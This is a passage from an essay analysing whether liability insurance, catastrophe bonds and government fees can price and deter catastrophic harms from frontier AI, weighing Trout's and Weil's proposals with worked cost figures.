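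These objections are serious, but the second also applies to Trout's own fee, which needs the same kind of estimate. A court looking at a near miss would at least have the logs of a real event. The fee, however, has the advantage of applying to developers that have never had a visible accident, including one whose model could help start a pandemic.

### Can anyone price the extreme risks?

Insurers doubt that catastrophic AI harms can be insured. Trout learned from conversations with them that a few might sell an AI developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects that nobody would offer more than $500 million. Nuclear operators pay an average of $1.5 million a year for $500 million of cover at each site, or 0.3% of the limit. At the rates Trout heard, the same amount of AI cover would cost $30 million to $50 million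 a year.

An insurer would need to charge a 10% rate, before expenses, if it expected to pay the full limit once every ten years. Insurers probably expect AI catastrophes less often than that, so much of the price is likely to be a charge for uncertainty about the risk.

Trout is more optimistic about what insurers could learn. He argues that they have coped fairly well with dangers they had thought about, even when the probabilities were very uncertain, and badly with dangers they hadn't. They hadn't considered terrorism before 2001 or long lockdowns before COVID-19, but he says they had considered cyberattacks. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims.

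The cyber example is weaker than it looks, because property insurers bore much of the cost of NotPetya. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, which the figure for cyber insurance doesn't include. Many of those property insurers had not considered cyberattacks. NotPetya was also small compared with what researchers think possible. Trout's own list includes a 2023 estimate that US insurers could face $30 billion of cyber losses in a one-in-250-year event, and another that a major attack could cost the US economy $1.1 trillion over five years.

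Insurers have now thought about AI catastrophe, which should help them price it but also helps them exclude it. US property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, and many insurers excluded the "millennium bug" before 2000. Trout and colleagues themselves advise insurers to exclude from existing policies both AI catastrophes that those policies cover unintentionally and failures of the companies that supply AI models. Insurers could then sell separate cover, but at present few would.

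Investors could take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds. They put up money in advance and earn a high return unless a specified disaster occurs, in which case they lose their money. Some researchers hope that the price of such bonds would reveal investors' estimate of the disaster's probability. Trout and colleagues reply that investors know far less than the developers, so somebody would still have to assess the risk first. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

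To address the shortage, Trout wants the law to require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover each for named catastrophes, with no exclusions for biological weapons or damaged infrastructure. Since that is four times what he thinks insurers would offer, the developers would have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would have to make insurers provide the cover jointly. A $2 billion policy would be useful after the software attack, but in a pandemic its main benefit would be that it had already paid for some inspections.

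### Does insuring small losses prevent large ones?

If Weil is right that precautions against ordinary losses also reduce extreme risks, insurance could help prevent disasters it can't pay for. His claim is more convincing for containment than for biology.

The nuclear power industry offers some support for this. After Three Mile Island, plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to join. Trout describes a case in which the institute took ignored warnings to a company's board and to the regulator, and the company lost two top executives. So an accident that cost insurers only $71 million led to reforms that probably made much worse accidents less likely. But small and large reactor accidents often start the same way, and the operators also feared that another accident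 would turn the public against all of them.

Insurance for small losses could also draw money away from the larger risks. Trout points out that developers already have good commercial reasons to fix common faults such as invented facts, because customers notice them. Premiums for ordinary claims would give developers another reason to work on those faults, but no reason to look for rare dangers. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question gave biased decisions as an example of such research, fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected, though the effect of a small change in wording is weak evidence for that.

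Insurers want to sell cover because it makes businesses more willing to adopt AI, so insurance could also increase the amount of AI in use. If insurers' conditions reduced the danger of each use by 20%, but insurance led to 50% more use, the total danger would be 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times its previous level. Weil's argument therefore holds only if precautions reduce the danger of each use enough to outweigh the growth in use.

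### What the evaluator's policy adds

An evaluator with a $5 million policy and $3 million of its own could pay at most $8 million, assuming no exclusion applied:

| Loss | Total cost | Share the evaluator could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital attack | $20 million | 40% |
| Software attack | $10 billion | 0.08% |
| Pandemic | $16 trillion | 0.00005% |

After the hospital attack, that money would matter to the victims, especially if the developer refused to pay. After the software attack, it would give each of the thousand companies $8,000, most of which would go to their lawyers. After the pandemic, it would give each of the 330 million Americans affected about two cents.

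Liability adds equally little deterrence at this scale. If two more weeks of biological testing cost the evaluator $200,000 and reduced the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 100,000, the tests would be worth $10 million to society. They would save the evaluator an expected $30 and its insurer an expected $50, so neither would have a financial reason to pay for them. Raising the policy limit to $25 million would increase the insurer's expected saving only to $250.

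A rule that applies before a disaster can do more to encourage testing. An evaluator that would lose a $2 million contract or its licence for skipping the tests has a reason to run them, even if no court could ever make it pay for the consequences. A developer that could cut a government fee by $10 million through better testing would have good reason to spend the $200,000 itself.

None of these arrangements could compensate for human extinction, because no claimants, courts or insurers would be left. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against it, so for this risk his fee would work purely as a tax on dangerous activity, with no payout. The evaluator's staff would already have a strong reason to avoid extinction, and their insurance would not add to it.
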